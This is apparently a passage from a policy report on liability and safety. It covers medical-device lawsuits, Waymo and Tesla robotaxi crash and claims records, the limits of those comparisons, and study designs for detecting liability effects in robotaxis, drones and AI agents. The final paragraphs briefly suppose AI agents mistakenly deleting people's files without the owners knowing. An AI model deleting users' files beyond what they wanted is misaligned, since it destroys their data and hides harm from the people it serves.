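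Lawsuits against a product's maker seem to harm innovation less. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. During a major set of lawsuits, which typically lasted about seven years, the firms being sued were about 40 percent less likely to seek approval for a new product of the same type. They did not cut back on other products, and their applications recovered after the lawsuits ended. Firms probably delayed partly because a redesign can help victims argue that the original was defective. The same worry could delay a fix to a robotaxi's software.

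The firms also shifted their research towards safety. Devices they introduced during or after the lawsuits had fewer reported problems, and deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of those reports. These results come closest to showing what matters for autonomous systems, which is whether a developer makes safer products when victims sue it. But Galasso and Luo didn't know how many patients had received each device. The improvement may only reflect doctors using the new devices less, or not using them on the sickest patients.

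### The robotaxi records

Waymo's latest figures cover 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95 percent fewer that caused a serious injury or death. Quartz (2026) reports 93 percent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, based on the 220 million miles Waymo had driven by March.

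Waymo and the human benchmark both count these crashes regardless of who was at fault. If a human driver rear-ends a stationary robotaxi and is hurt, the crash counts against the robotaxi. This is the right measure for comparing total harm, but it doesn't show how many injuries Waymo would have to pay for.

Swiss Re, which sells insurance to insurance companies, worked with Waymo on a study of liability claims over 25 million miles. *Waymo's safety record marks a turning point for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims and 88 percent fewer property damage claims than human drivers. Waymo had only two injury claims and nine property claims, so the true reduction in injury claims could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 percent to almost 100 percent. The study also misses some of the residual risk, because a pedestrian who is hurt but thinks nobody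 was to blame may never make a claim.

Tesla's robotaxi record is much shorter. According to Changing Lanes, the company had reported 15 crashes in about 800,000 miles by mid-March 2026, or one every 53,000 miles. Tesla estimates that human drivers have a minor collision every 229,000 miles. The table compares these records.

| Record | Miles | Crashes or claims | Expected from human drivers over the same distance |
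|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, crashes with any injury | 270 million | About 185 | About 1,030 |
| Swiss Re and Waymo, injury claims | 25 million | 2 | 26 |
| Swiss Re and Waymo, property claims | 25 million | 9 | 78 |
| Tesla robotaxis, all reported crashes | 0.8 million | 15 | 3 or 4 |

The first row follows from Waymo's estimate that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. The last row can't be compared directly with the others, because it includes crashes that hurt nobody.

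### How far to trust the comparisons

Both favourable records come at least partly from Waymo, which wrote the crash analysis and was a partner in the Swiss Re study. Waymo's involvement is less worrying because the company bases its crash counts on reports it must file with the federal government and publishes its data and methods. Quartz reports that the research was also peer reviewed. Outsiders can check the counts, but they still have to judge whether Waymo chose the right human drivers for comparison.

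The average human driver is a low standard, partly because some people drive old cars with weak brakes. Swiss Re and Waymo also compared the robotaxis with newer human-driven cars, many of which brake automatically. The reduction in injury claims was still 90 percent, so the age of the cars explains little of the gap. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would probably narrow the gap more.

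Waymo's cars drive on city streets that the company has mapped in advance, and Waymo compares them with human driving on similar streets, so the results may not hold in snow, in the countryside or in a city that is new to the company. Robotaxis also drive some miles with nobody inside, as in Santa Monica. An empty car has no passengers to injure, which lowers its injury count without making anyone outside safer, though this doesn't affect the pedestrian figure.

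Even 270 million miles is too few to say much about deaths. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have had about three over that distance. Minor collisions are frequent enough to count, but the totals depend on the reporting rules. Waymo (2025) notes that the government changed those rules in June 2025, so the new rules could explain part of any later change in reported minor crashes.

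The insurers' reservations described earlier, about narrow deployments and missing claims data, are good reasons to be unsure how widely the results apply and how much to charge. They give little reason to doubt that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on the streets where they now drive.

A good average crash rate can still hide a specific fault. During the 2025–26 school year, the Austin school district recorded at least 25 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses with red lights flashing and stop arms out, according to Changing Lanes. Waymo changed its software in December 2025, but more cases followed in January and March. Passing a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't add to the crash figures or give anyone a claim for damages.

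Tesla's record is harder to interpret. If its cars crashed as rarely as Tesla says humans do, 15 crashes in that distance would be extremely unlikely. But the federal reports can include slight contacts that a human driver would never mention, so some of the gap may come from differences in what is counted. Tesla had withheld the written descriptions of all 15 crashes as confidential business information. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether another car hit a robotaxi at a red light or the robotaxi drove into a cyclist.

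Withholding reports may also protect a company from lawsuits. Between 1999 and 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration kept 5.8 million reports of medical device problems out of its public database. Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits were more likely where there were more public reports, while additional hidden reports made no difference. If the same is true of robotaxis, a company that keeps its crash descriptions secret will pay for fewer of its crashes, and so have less reason to prevent them.

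### Did accepting liability make Waymo safer?

Waymo accepts legal responsibility for its driving system and has the best published safety record. Changing Lanes treats that acceptance as a sign of quality, because a company's willingness to pay for crashes depends on whether it trusts its cars. That may be right, but it would mean Waymo accepted liability because its cars were already safe enough to make liability inexpensive, so its record is not evidence that accepting liability made them safer.

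A safe robotaxi company could pay for every injury crash its cars are in, whoever was at fault, and cover the cost in its fares. Suppose, as a rough figure, that an injury crash costs $100,000 on average. At Waymo's rate of about 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, the company would pay about 7 cents a mile. If its cars drove no better than people, who have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, it would pay about 38 cents a mile, which would be much harder to cover in fares.

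Waymo may instead have accepted liability first and spent more on safety because of it, and its record today could look the same. A third possibility is that something else caused both. Waymo had a rich parent company and many years to test its cars, which would help it drive safely and pay claims. It had also watched Cruise lose its permits. A single safe company that accepts liability is consistent with all of these explanations.

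Comparing Waymo with Tesla doesn't show whether liability rules affect accident rates, because the two companies face much the same liability when their robotaxis injure people outside the car. Both run driverless taxis in Austin under Texas law, and each developed the system it operates. Liability law is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between their crash rates. Waymo's longer testing and additional sensors are more likely explanations.

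A better test would need a change in liability that the companies did not choose. Texas introduced a new permit system for driverless vehicles in May 2026, without requiring companies to accept liability. If the state later added that requirement, researchers could compare crash rates before and after. The comparison would be less reliable if Texas acted in response to a run of bad crashes, since the crash rate would probably fall afterwards anyway.

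Researchers would need about 350 crashes before a change in liability rules to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent fall in crashes. At the crash rate Tesla reported, that would take about 19 million miles of driving before the change and another 19 million after it. Detecting the same fall in Waymo's injury crashes would take more than 500 million miles in each period, nearly twice what Waymo had driven by June.

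Comparing Texas with other states would not solve the problem, because a developer normally uses the same driving software everywhere. If liability in Texas led it to improve the software, pedestrians in Arizona would benefit too, and the difference between the states would disappear. Researchers would do better to look at decisions the company makes city by city, such as how fast its cars go near schools and whether they avoid those streets in the morning. If those precautions increased in Texas right after the liability change but not elsewhere, that would be good evidence that liability caused the increase.

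### Drones and AI agents

Delivery drones don't yet have anything like the two decades of accident records that Helland and Tabarrok used. Investigators have described individual crashes, such as the two in Arizona, but calculating a crash rate also requires the number of flights. The damage reports in the FAA's proposed rule would supply only the number of crashes.

If a company flying similar drones over similar terrain checked for obstacles more often in the few states with strict liability for damage on the ground than elsewhere, that would suggest the law had made it more careful. Obstacle checks suit this comparison better than software does because the company can vary them from one depot to the next.

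Accident rates are harder to measure for AI agents than for cars because agents have no obvious unit of use comparable to a mile driven, and someone whose files an agent deletes may never find out what happened. California's AB 316 changed the law on a known date, so harm before and after it could be compared, but it removed only one defence, and developers replace their models so often that any change in harm could have many causes. Cyber insurance, described earlier, is the nearest precedent, and researchers still dispute what it achieved.

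A company that stores other people's files might be able to produce better evidence. It could count the deletions agents make on its servers and how many of those the owners later ask it to reverse. Researchers could then see whether the share of mistaken deletions fell more among agents whose operators had become liable than among those whose operators had not.
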